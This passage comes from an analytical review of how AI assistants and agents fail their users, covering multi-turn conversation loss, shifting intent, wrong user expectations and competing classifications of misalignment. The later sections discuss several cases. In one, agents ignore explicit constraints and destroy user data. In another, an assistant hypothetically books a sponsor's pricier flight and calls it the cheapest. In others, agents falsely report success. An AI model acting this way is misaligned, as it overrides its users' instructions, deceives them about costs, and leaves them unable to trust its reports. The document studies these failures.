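Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues measured a model's aptitude by its score in the best tenth of runs on an instruction, and its unreliability by the gap between the best and worst tenths. When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average.

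The models tended to offer complete solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on their own wrong answers when given new details. This resembles premature execution followed by anchoring, except that the early draft anchors the model rather than the user. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies probably introduced further assumptions. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

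Repeating the requirements helped, but less than giving them all at the start. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the user gave the requirements one at a time, 76.6 when the user also restated them all in a final message, and 90.9 when the user gave them all in the first message. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the requirements than to keep correcting the old one.

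Newer models have improved only modestly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on more recent models, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used four of the original tasks and put the pieces in a more logical order, but GPT-5.2's average still fell from just over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require several facts, whether or not the system could retrieve documents.

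The simulated user may account for some of this loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call the simulated user passive because it doesn't correct the model's mistaken assumptions as a real person might. But it always supplies every necessary detail eventually, which real users often don't, so Laban and colleagues expect greater losses in real conversations.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also dispute the explanation. They separate the chance that a model identifies the user's intent from the chance that it can then do the task. If a model identifies the intent half the time, succeeds in 95% of those cases and never succeeds otherwise, it will succeed in 47.5% of conversations. They argue that models can still do the tasks but misread what users want, and that larger models or better training alone can't fix this because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

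The separation is useful, but the last step doesn't fit the experiment, because the conversation contained all the details by the final message. The researchers' remedy relies on this. Having another model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%. The difficulty seems to be in combining information across messages, and there is no obvious reason training couldn't improve that.

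Models also do worse on ordinary follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. But follow-ups may be harder than opening questions, so this is weaker evidence that the conversation itself causes the drop.

### When the user changes their mind

When users change their minds, some of the earlier conversation no longer applies. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models with users who revised details or switched to a different task partway through. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower than when users made a single complete request. On software repairs, several agents, including GPT-5.1, used all 100 of their allowed tool calls.

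Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, point out that earlier tests of this kind stated each change explicitly, whereas real users may mention only part of a change or say nothing. They designed Drift-Bench++ to test agents under these harder conditions.

Each test begins with a task whose outcome a program can check, such as finding a product in a simulated shop or dealing with a retail or airline customer. The researchers list the conditions that define what the user wants, such as a colour and a maximum price. They then introduce one of 11 types of fault into the opening request, such as leaving out a condition or giving a wrong value. To confirm that the fault has the intended effect, they run both the true request and the faulty one and compare the results.

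The simulated user has limited patience. Every question from the agent uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little remains, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user's goal may change as patience runs down or when the agent asks about something the user could reconsider. For example, a question about colour might make the user prefer a different colour. The user doesn't fully state the new goal, so the agent has to discover it.

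The table gives success rates for agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best method varies from column to column.

| Task | Never asks | Best method | Never asks, after a change | Best method, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 52.5% | 58.0% | 45.9% | 53.3% |
| Retail service | 49.9% | 71.6% | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Airline service | 46.6% | 59.5% | 28.7% | 40.8% |

Asking questions helped most in customer service, where agents change orders and bookings, though the airline results varied considerably between runs, especially after the goal changed. But in the shop, one method that asked questions succeeded only 45.6% of the time, worse than never asking.

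Agents also succeeded quite often without learning everything the user wanted. A simple question-asking agent completed 54.8% of the shop tasks, but it drew out all the hidden requirements and then succeeded in only 19.2%. A success rate alone can therefore overstate how well an agent understands its users.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed 16,596 sessions from a real, unnamed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% involved some misalignment between the request and the user's intent. These sessions required more tool calls and received lower scores. Company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the data, so others can't check the figure.

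Drift-Bench++ accounts for conversations changing what users want, but its simulated users always move from one definite goal to another. It therefore tests how agents handle a changed goal, but not how they handle a user who doesn't yet have one, such as the essay writer.

### Requests that contradict each other

Users may also add a request without noticing that it clashes with an earlier one. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, call this an implicit conflict. In their example, a user asks for a trip for his wife and children, then adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. If he had said the children were no longer coming, he would have made an explicit revision, and the assistant could have updated the plan.

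The researchers built a set of 300 dialogues from public chat logs and labelled 127 as implicit conflicts, 86 as explicit revisions and 87 as normal. They first had 16 models reply to 60 of the conflicts without special instructions. On average, the models recognised the conflict in 19.8% of their replies, and the best models did so in 31.7%.

Asking the models to classify the dialogues helped some of them. Kimi K2.6 identified 55.1% of the 127 conflicts, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 43.3% and GPT-5.5 identified 11.0%. The models often mistook a conflict for a normal continuation. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, improved from 12.6% to 84.1% after training on synthetic examples. A deployer could use a model like this to check each message before the main assistant replies.

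However, whether two requests conflict is partly a matter of judgement. The parents may have arranged a babysitter, in which case the jazz show fits the trip. The test of open replies also counted a response as correct only if it recognised the conflict, so a model that planned something separate for the children without comment would have failed. In a case like this, it may be enough for the assistant to plan the evening as requested and add that the children will need someone to look after them.

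## Wrong expectations of what the system can do

A user who knows what they want and says so clearly can still be wrong about what the system will do. They may expect too much, like the traveller who thought the booking assistant had bought a ticket, or too little, like someone who retypes a table from a photograph because they don't know the assistant can read images.

Besides misjudging a system's abilities, users may misjudge its permissions (what it can access and change), its memory (what it keeps from one conversation to the next) or its role (which parts of the work it will do).

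| Belief about | Expects too much | Expects too little |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Signs a contract on the strength of an unreliable translation | Translates a simple email by hand when the assistant would have done it well |
| Permissions | Thinks an assistant has booked a flight when it can only search for fares | Doesn't realise that an agent can email customers |
| Memory | Expects a chatbot to remember last week's conversation | Tells a chatbot a secret in the belief that it keeps nothing |
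| Role | Expects an assistant to object to a bad plan | Gathers sources for a presentation that the assistant would have researched |

Users who underestimate a system's ability mostly waste time, but underestimating its permissions can be dangerous, because a programmer who doesn't know that an agent can reach the live database has no reason to watch what it does there.

Users can also misjudge a product because they have seen what its underlying model can do elsewhere. The model behind the Lisbon assistant might be able to buy tickets in another company's app, so someone who had used that app would have good reason to assume, mistakenly, that the Lisbon assistant could buy them too.

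### What a wrong expectation costs

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. Delegating it to an assistant takes 5 minutes, and if the assistant fails, the user still has the 30 minutes of work to do. If the chance of success is p, the expected time is:

5 + (1 − p) × 30 minutes

The assistant's true success rate is 60%, but three users hold different beliefs about it.

| Believed chance of success | Predicted time | Decision | Actual average time |
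|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 minutes | Delegate | 17 minutes |
| 60% | 17 minutes | Delegate | 17 minutes |
| 10% | 32 minutes | Do it by hand | 30 minutes |

The optimist's tasks take more than twice as long as predicted, but delegating still saves 13 minutes on average. The pessimist misses that saving by choosing not to delegate, having predicted that it would be slower than working by hand.

Delegating is worthwhile when p is above 1/6, or about 17%. A wrong belief changes the user's decision only if it puts them on the wrong side of that threshold, so the optimist does no worse than the user with the correct belief.

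If each failure takes an extra hour to discover and undo, the threshold rises to about 72%. Delegating then takes 41 minutes on average, so the optimist loses 11 minutes per task. The pessimist is still wrong about the success rate but is right not to delegate.

An expectation that is too low can last a long time, because a user who never delegates to the system gets no new evidence about what it can do. Users who expect too much at least have a chance to learn from failures.

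### Why a useful result can disappoint

According to expectation-disconfirmation theory, people's satisfaction depends both on a result and on how it compares with what they expected. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) describes a version that marketing and software researchers have used. When a system does worse than expected (negative disconfirmation), people become less satisfied and less willing to use it, while exceeding expectations can raise satisfaction.

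In the example, the optimist expected to spend 8 minutes but spent 17, 9 more than expected. A user who believed the success rate was 20% would have expected to spend 29 minutes, delegated anyway, and spent 12 fewer than expected. Both users saved 13 minutes, but according to the theory, only the second will be pleased.

Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of how useful a system is. A company could raise it by promising less, though if it promised too little, people wouldn't use the system. Kocielnik and colleagues note that earlier marketing studies manipulated expectations by deceiving people, for example by showing them only the good or only the bad reviews of a product. They doubt this would work as well for a system people use repeatedly, because they would eventually learn how well it performs.

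### When experience doesn't correct the mistake

Using a system doesn't always show people how much it helps, however. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they used AI, most worked in the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

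Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Specialists in economics and machine learning who forecast the result predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers didn't have to use the AI tools, but screen recordings suggest that they did in about 84% of the tasks where they could. They were on the wrong side of the threshold described in the earlier example and didn't find out.

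These developers had no direct way to see that AI had fallen short of their expectations, because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't generally bad at estimating, but they misjudged what AI contributed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker, although the researchers found no clear evidence that people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

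The slowdown itself may be specific to this setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

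METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

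Although the developers were too optimistic about how much time AI would save, their predictions may still have been useful for choosing tasks. The blogger TFD (2026) re-analyzed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Knowing about this kind of error may also make people more cautious. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, looking back, and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, and METR suspects that they had the earlier findings in mind. Their lower estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

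### Judging one task by another

People can't test a general-purpose system on everything, so they judge it by the tasks they have seen it do. This works fairly well for judging other people, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add up a bill, but it is less reliable for language models.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other, more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get ten correct answers to ten questions. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they give it ten questions of each type, it will get 20 right and 10 wrong, and they won't have expected the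 errors.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 types of task, including academic subjects and logic puzzles. In a pilot, seeing one answer usually did not change what people expected on another randomly chosen question, so the researchers looked for pairs of questions where it would.

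They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. One wrong answer may therefore lower a user's expectations more than one right answer raises them, which would help to explain why some people underestimate these systems.

Finally, Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted beliefs with how eight models actually performed. If b is the user's estimated chance that an answer will be right, a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores:

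α × (1 − b)

α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379, and Alpaca had the highest, 0.392.

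Vafa and colleagues conclude that capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal rests on a tiny gap at the strict threshold. Because of the scaling, the score there depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers a model got wrong, so GPT-4 gains very little from getting fewer wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that a careful user would be better off with Alpaca. All eight models are now old, and people who use these systems every day may have learned to generalise differently since 2024.

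### Fluent explanations

People also judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. The answers, each with an explanation, came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

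People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, their ratings identified the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

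Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were right. When people read long explanations, their ratings picked out the right answer 54% of the time. When they read only a short statement without reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", their ratings did so 57% of the time, which wasn't meaningfully different.

The amount of overconfidence is specific to the experiment. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A person used to more reliable answers might reasonably have expected better. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. A physicist reading an explanation about colliding carts would probably notice more of the errors.

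### Agents as advertised

Companies tell people what to expect from a product before they try it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents. The advertised uses fell into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides and websites, and doing research or making recommendations.

They then watched 31 people try these kinds of tasks with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

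Participants generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, and were mostly impressed. Shome and colleagues still identified five barriers:

- The agents didn't behave as users expected.
- They required trust, such as access to accounts, before users had grounds for it.
- They didn't adapt to different ways of working together.
- They produced too much information and made users spell out too much.
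- They were poor at recognising their own mistakes and limits.

Participants were often confused about who was supposed to do what. Operator had no slide-making tool, so it prompted them to use a "Take Over" button to sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". This participant had first overestimated what Operator could do and then, after misunderstanding the button, underestimated it.

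Others expected too little of the agent from the start. One participant thought they would have to supply source material for the slides, and was pleased when the agent did the research itself. Because they expected so little, some people broke the task into steps and gave the agent only the first, which it treated as the whole job.

Failures didn't always correct these beliefs. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Because Operator generally froze without an error message, many people didn't realise it had failed, or they blamed their own computer.

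A good experience with one task was also a poor guide to another. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, participants gave Operator 88.8 for holiday planning but 69.8 for making slides. Manus scored 78.0 for holiday planning and 90.6 for slides. Someone who had planned a holiday with Operator could reasonably have expected better slides than they got. These averages come from groups of only 10 to 13 people, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

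Shome and colleagues describe the barriers as failures to meet the expectations that marketing creates. That is plausible, but they didn't compare people who had seen the marketing with people who hadn't, and their participants may have got their ideas from chatbots, films or friends. Operator has since become part of ChatGPT Agent, so some of the problems they found may be gone.

### Machines that look almost human

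A human-like face or body can suggest human abilities. Sometimes designers want this, as with a robot patient that trainee doctors practise on. But a machine that seems almost human can also make people uncomfortable, which Harland and colleagues list as one consequence of an expectation mismatch.

The discomfort is usually called the uncanny valley effect. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori drew a hypothetical graph of how people respond to machines that resemble humans. In his graph, people's affinity for a machine rises as it becomes more human-like. Affinity then drops sharply, forming the valley, when the machine is nearly human and seems cold and eerie. It recovers as the machine becomes indistinguishable from a person.

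Researchers disagree about how to measure the uncanny valley effect. Ho and MacDorman (2017), in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, point out that on one widely used set of scales, ratings of human likeness and likeability rose and fell together. If people rate a robot as more human because they like it, the valley will be hard to detect. To revise their own scales, Ho and MacDorman had 30 people sort 12 characters, including robots, animated figures and two real people. Then 1,311 students rated videos of the characters. On the new scales, eeriness was almost unrelated to human likeness overall (r = 0.04), so the two ratings at least measure different things.

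The size of the effect also depends on what researchers ask people to rate. In a meta-analysis, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021) found some of the largest effects for ratings of how threatening, likeable, familiar or eerie something was. Real robots don't follow Mori's curve closely. Ho and MacDorman cite a study of many robots in which a similar curve accounted for only about 29% of the variation in people's ratings.

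One explanation for the discomfort is mismatched features, such as a human face with mechanical movements. That would be a kind of expectation mismatch, since the face leads people to expect a person's movements. Another is that people find it hard to decide whether something is a robot or a human, which could make them uneasy even if they had no false beliefs about what it could do. Ho and MacDorman favour an explanation based on the boundary between these categories, but list several rival theories.

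The evidence therefore only partly supports Harland and colleagues' claim. Human-like machines can be unsettling, but it isn't clear that wrong expectations of their ability are the reason. The students in Ho and MacDorman's survey also watched short clips rather than working with the characters, so their ratings can't show whether the unease lasts once someone has used a robot for a month.

### Setting expectations in advance

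A designer can try to correct expectations before anyone uses the system. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the user's calendar. In a pretest, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint most users.

Researchers tried three ways of setting people's expectations of an assistant that detects meeting requests: stating its accuracy, explaining with examples how it recognised a request, and giving users a control for how readily it highlighted sentences. They ran two studies, with 150 and 400 participants. The techniques changed people's expectations and, when the assistant was tuned to avoid false alarms, made people more satisfied and more willing to accept it.

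The type of error mattered too. People preferred an assistant that missed few real requests, even if it raised more false alarms, probably because they could easily ignore an unnecessary highlight but had to enter a missed meeting by hand. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

These results fit disconfirmation theory, since the assistant was equally inaccurate with and without the preparation. But satisfaction is an incomplete test, because greater acceptance of an assistant that is wrong half the time helps users only if the assistant still saves them work. A better test would be whether people know when to rely on it, which is part of what researchers mean by calibrated trust.

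A single accuracy figure suits an assistant with one job, but can mislead users of a general-purpose one. Suppose the assistant in the delegation example succeeds at 95% of routine tasks and 25% of unusual ones, and the user has equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 60%. If each failure adds an hour, a user who knows only that figure should do everything by hand, at 30 minutes a task. A user who knows both rates can delegate only the routine tasks and average about 20 minutes a task.

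Steyvers and colleagues tested a more specific approach, in which the wording of each answer reflects the model's confidence in it. They showed people explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then analysed only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

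But matching the wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but rarely knew a better one. The warning would be more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask a colleague. The result comes from selecting existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a system that always worked this way.

The approach depends on a reliable measure of confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of current models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An assistant that simply reported its confidence would therefore encourage users to expect too much of it on hard tasks, where they most need a warning, and too little on the easiest tasks, which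 they could safely delegate.

Telling users in advance what a system can do may also do little to correct their beliefs about its permissions and role. Operator's opening screen showed a grid of example tasks, but participants still didn't understand why they needed to sign in to another service. A plain statement at the start, such as "I can draft the slides, but you will need to sign in to Google so that I can save them", would address that confusion.

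### How quickly a correct expectation goes out of date

Even an accurate understanding of a system can become outdated within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the work of 41 contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of their working days that reached an effort level of 12 hours or more rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The share at 24 hours or more rose from 0.7% to 8.2%.

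One person can't do more than 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so help from AI is a likely explanation, although a day's contributions might include work from earlier days. Epoch AI says the results suggest such help but aren't causal evidence. The rise wasn't steady, since the 12-hour share was 14.9% in the project's first few months, when there was much less data. Still, an estimate of how much developers could do with these tools that was accurate in mid-2025 would probably have been too low by mid-2026.

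This is a particular problem for people who have stopped using a system. Suppose the pessimist in the delegation example was once right that the assistant succeeded only 10% of the time, but it has since improved to 60%. They now lose 13 minutes per task by refusing to delegate, and they see no results that would change their mind.

Trying the system again occasionally would take little extra time and could reveal that it has improved. If the success rate is still 10%, delegating a task takes an average of 32 minutes instead of the 30 it takes by hand, so three trials add 6 minutes in total. If the rate has risen to 60%, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the three will succeed. The trials should be on tasks where a failure is easy to spot and undo. If each failure wasted an extra hour, three trials at a 10% success rate would take nearly three hours longer on average than doing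 the work by hand.

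## Whether the three classes hold up on hard cases

Most of the examples so far fit one of the three classes fairly well. But an agent that ignores a clear instruction doesn't obviously belong to any of them. An assistant that calls a sponsor's flight the cheapest could belong to more than one, as could an agent that reports success after failing.

### A clear instruction, ignored

An agent that deletes a chart to shorten a report after the user told it to leave the charts alone has ignored a clear instruction. Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of the violated constraints in their coding sessions to failures like this, where the instruction was clear and nothing more specific explained the agent's behaviour. Such failures were also the most common cause overall.

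An interpretation gap exists only if the agent misunderstood the instruction, and it can be hard to tell whether it did. Under the study's coding rules, the "constraint violation" label applies only to instructions that a developer stated literally, but one of the study's examples is less clear. A developer wanted help setting up login without passwords, and the agent's changes destroyed existing user data. The researchers describe the need to protect that data as something the agent should have inferred once the loss was visible, so the first deletion looks like a missed implication. After the developer complained, the agent made changes that would have deleted the user accounts again, which is much closer to ignoring an instruction.

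A goal conflict requires some tendency in the agent that outweighs the instruction. Tang and colleagues found signs of one in 4.91% of the violated constraints, where an agent's default behaviour overrode a stated preference. For example, some agents added checks for unusual cases that the data didn't need to scripts the developer wanted to keep minimal. An ignored instruction isn't enough to show a hidden goal, because if it were, no ignored instruction could count as a simple failure.

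Reversing the instruction is one way to tell the difference. Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks with the instruction to write no comments in the code, then the same 100 tasks with the instruction to comment every function. If the agent breaks the ban 30 times but forgets the comments only twice, it probably has a tendency to write comments that sometimes outweighs what the user says. If it breaks each instruction 16 times, it is just unreliable, and a competing goal explains nothing. (The two instructions would have to be about equally hard to follow.)

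If the deletion counted as an expectation mismatch because the user expected the agent to leave the charts alone, every misalignment would count as one, since users don't expect misread requests or sponsored flights either. The label also doesn't fit when the user's expectations are accurate. A developer may know that an agent ignores one instruction in 20 and still lose a chart when it does.

So the division needs a fourth kind, which one could call an execution failure: the system understands the instruction and has no competing goal, but doesn't carry it out. Research on human error already has room for this. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) applies a scheme from that field to robots, with three types of error:

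- A mistake is an error in planning. The agent decides to delete the chart because it wrongly thinks the user would accept that.
- A lapse is the loss of a correct plan. The agent intends to keep the charts, but the instruction drops out of its working context during a long job.
- A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan. The agent intends to delete a paragraph and deletes the chart beside it.

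An interpretation gap usually leads to a mistake, while lapses and slips are execution failures. The "context loss" that Tang and colleagues found in some episodes resembles a lapse. However, their label covers any output that contradicts the earlier conversation, whether or not the agent had lost track of it.

Faulty code raises the same difficulty. By the study's definition, the agent had the right intention and scope but wrote code that didn't work. A bug could reasonably be called incompetence rather than misalignment, in which case the three classes needn't cover it. That argument is less convincing when the agent ignores a prohibition, because instructions are the user's main way of controlling the agent.

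### The sponsor's flight, described as the cheapest

Suppose the Lisbon assistant books the sponsor's €140 flight and tells the user it was the cheapest, although another suitable flight cost €95. This is worse than the behaviour in the flight experiments, where researchers found no false statements about price.

The assistant has a goal the user doesn't share, which is a goal conflict. The user also has false beliefs about the fare and about whom the assistant is working for, which makes this an expectation mismatch about the assistant's role too. The classes can therefore overlap.

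If the travel company removed its instruction to favour the sponsor, the assistant would have no reason to book the more expensive flight or misdescribe it, and both problems would probably disappear. If the company instead told the user about the sponsorship, the user would know to check the fare, but the assistant would still push the €140 flight. The goal conflict therefore causes the false belief. The user pays €45 too much because of the conflict, and the false belief keeps them from asking for a correction.

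An assistant with no sponsor could write the same sentence for other reasons. It might copy the wrong line from a list of fares, which would be an execution failure. It would be an interpretation gap if the assistant instead took "as cheaply as possible" to mean the lowest price including a checked bag, which costs €60 extra on the €95 flight and nothing on the other.

### A false report of success

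A false report usually accompanies another failure, as when the agent hasn't finished the work but tells the user that it has. In 27.56% of the inaccurate reports Tang and colleagues found, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, for example by claiming to have met a condition when it hadn't.

The user wrongly expects the agent's reports to be reliable, which is an expectation mismatch. The false belief this report creates is not itself one, because it is about what the agent has done, and the class covers only beliefs about what a system can or will do.

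The report could have had several causes. The agent may have interpreted "complete" to mean that the code exists rather than that it works, or it may have planned to run a test and never done so. Training that rewards confident, finished-sounding answers could also have given it a tendency to claim success, which would make the case an approval-seeking goal conflict. The researchers marked the cause as impossible to determine in the session where a developer asked for confirmation that a feature worked and then got a database error.

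Tang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by labelling what went wrong separately from why. In their scheme, an inaccurate report is a symptom that can have any cause, or no identifiable one. The three classes mix the two, since "goal conflict" names a cause while "expectation mismatch" describes the state the user ends up in, whatever the cause.

### Whether a mistaken belief is misalignment at all

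One objection to the division is that an expectation mismatch isn't misalignment, because the error is in what the user believes. If someone believes that a pocket calculator can translate French, the calculator isn't misaligned.

*Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020), which Harland and colleagues cite for this kind, states the objection more precisely. It sorts robot failures by whether the designers meant the system to act as it did and whether, in retrospect, it should have.

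| Failure | Did the designers mean it to act this way? | Should it have, in retrospect? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Yes | No |
| System | No | No |
| Expectation | Yes | Yes |

They add user failures, in which a person does something they aren't supposed to. These matter only if they lead to another type of failure.

In an expectation failure, then, the system should do the same thing next time. One of their examples is a robot that drives off in the middle of an interaction because its battery needs charging. This may startle the user, but the robot does need to charge. If this is misalignment, the user can "align" the robot by reading the manual, without anyone changing it, which seems an odd use of the word.

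If alignment is a relation between a system and its user, then a user's mistaken expectations can be a form of misalignment, and changing either the system or the user can correct it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni et al., 2025) describes a coding assistant that is asked for code in a language it hasn't learned. By saying that it can't write the code, the assistant aligns the user's expectations with its abilities. Long and Chilton likewise describe a mismatch that arises when a user comes to rely on a memory the agent doesn't have.

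The system can also be at fault in an expectation failure. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss a robot that doesn't turn when a user expects it to look round the room. The robot doesn't need to turn, so this is an expectation failure, but they think a design failure is probably behind it, because the robot doesn't explain what it is doing.

The reply succeeds for misalignment with a user, which is by definition a relation between the user and the system. The objection still holds for alignment in the wider sense, since a user's false belief isn't evidence that a model has the wrong aims. Correcting the user's beliefs also doesn't fix the other kinds of misalignment. A traveller who learns about the sponsor and checks every fare elsewhere understands the assistant accurately, but it still works against them. Long and Chilton make the related point that people adapting to an agent doesn't in itself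 count as alignment.

### Rival classifications

Many classifications of these problems build on Donald Norman's description of two gaps that any user of a machine has to cross. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out what input will achieve the user's goal. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what state the system is in. A traveller booking a ticket online has to find the right buttons, then judge whether the page that appears means they have a ticket.

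Terry and colleagues adapt this to systems whose users describe an outcome rather than choosing each operation. They distinguish three things that a user and a system need to align on, and illustrate them with a request to "write a TODO app":

- Specification alignment concerns what to do. The assistant might say that it will write the app in JavaScript and let users add and delete items.
- Process alignment concerns how to do it, such as which code libraries the assistant will use.
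- Evaluation alignment concerns checking and understanding the result. The assistant might run the app in a protected environment so that the user can try it.

Norman's gulf of execution splits into a specification gulf and a process gulf. The process gulf also extends into evaluation, because knowing how a system reached a result can help a user judge that result.

Long and Chilton adopt these three classes and add two that concern repeated use. Adaptation is what the agent should carry forward from earlier exchanges, and recalibration is how people revise their trust and expectations as they learn what the agent can do.

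*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and divides the field into two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" means building human goals and values into AI systems, and "aligning humans to AI" means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to those systems.

*LCAM* covers only conversational systems and describes five kinds of fit: whether users notice what matters (perceptual), share the system's meaning (semantic), receive a suitable emotional tone (affective), can reason with its answers (cognitive), and understand its authority and limits (ethical). Each can fail through too little support, called underfit, or too much, called overreach. Overreach here includes being too intimate or too authoritative, not just doing more than the user asked.

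None of these works uses the three kinds of misalignment, so the placements in this table are approximate.

| Classification | Separates cases by | Goal conflict | Interpretation gap | Expectation mismatch | Ignored instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Whether the system acted as designed, and whether it should have | Design or expectation failure, depending on who judges | System or design failure | Expectation failure | System failure |
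| Terry and colleagues | Stage of the exchange | Process, if over means; no clear place if over ends | Specification | Specification; evaluation for beliefs about results | Specification or process |
| Shen and colleagues | Which party has to change | AI to humans | AI to humans | Humans to AI | AI to humans |
| *LCAM* | Type of fit, and too little or too much | Mostly ethical | Semantic | Perceptual or ethical | No layer of its own |
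| Long and Chilton | Stage of the exchange, and change over time | Process, if over means; no clear place if over ends | Specification | Recalibration | Specification or process |

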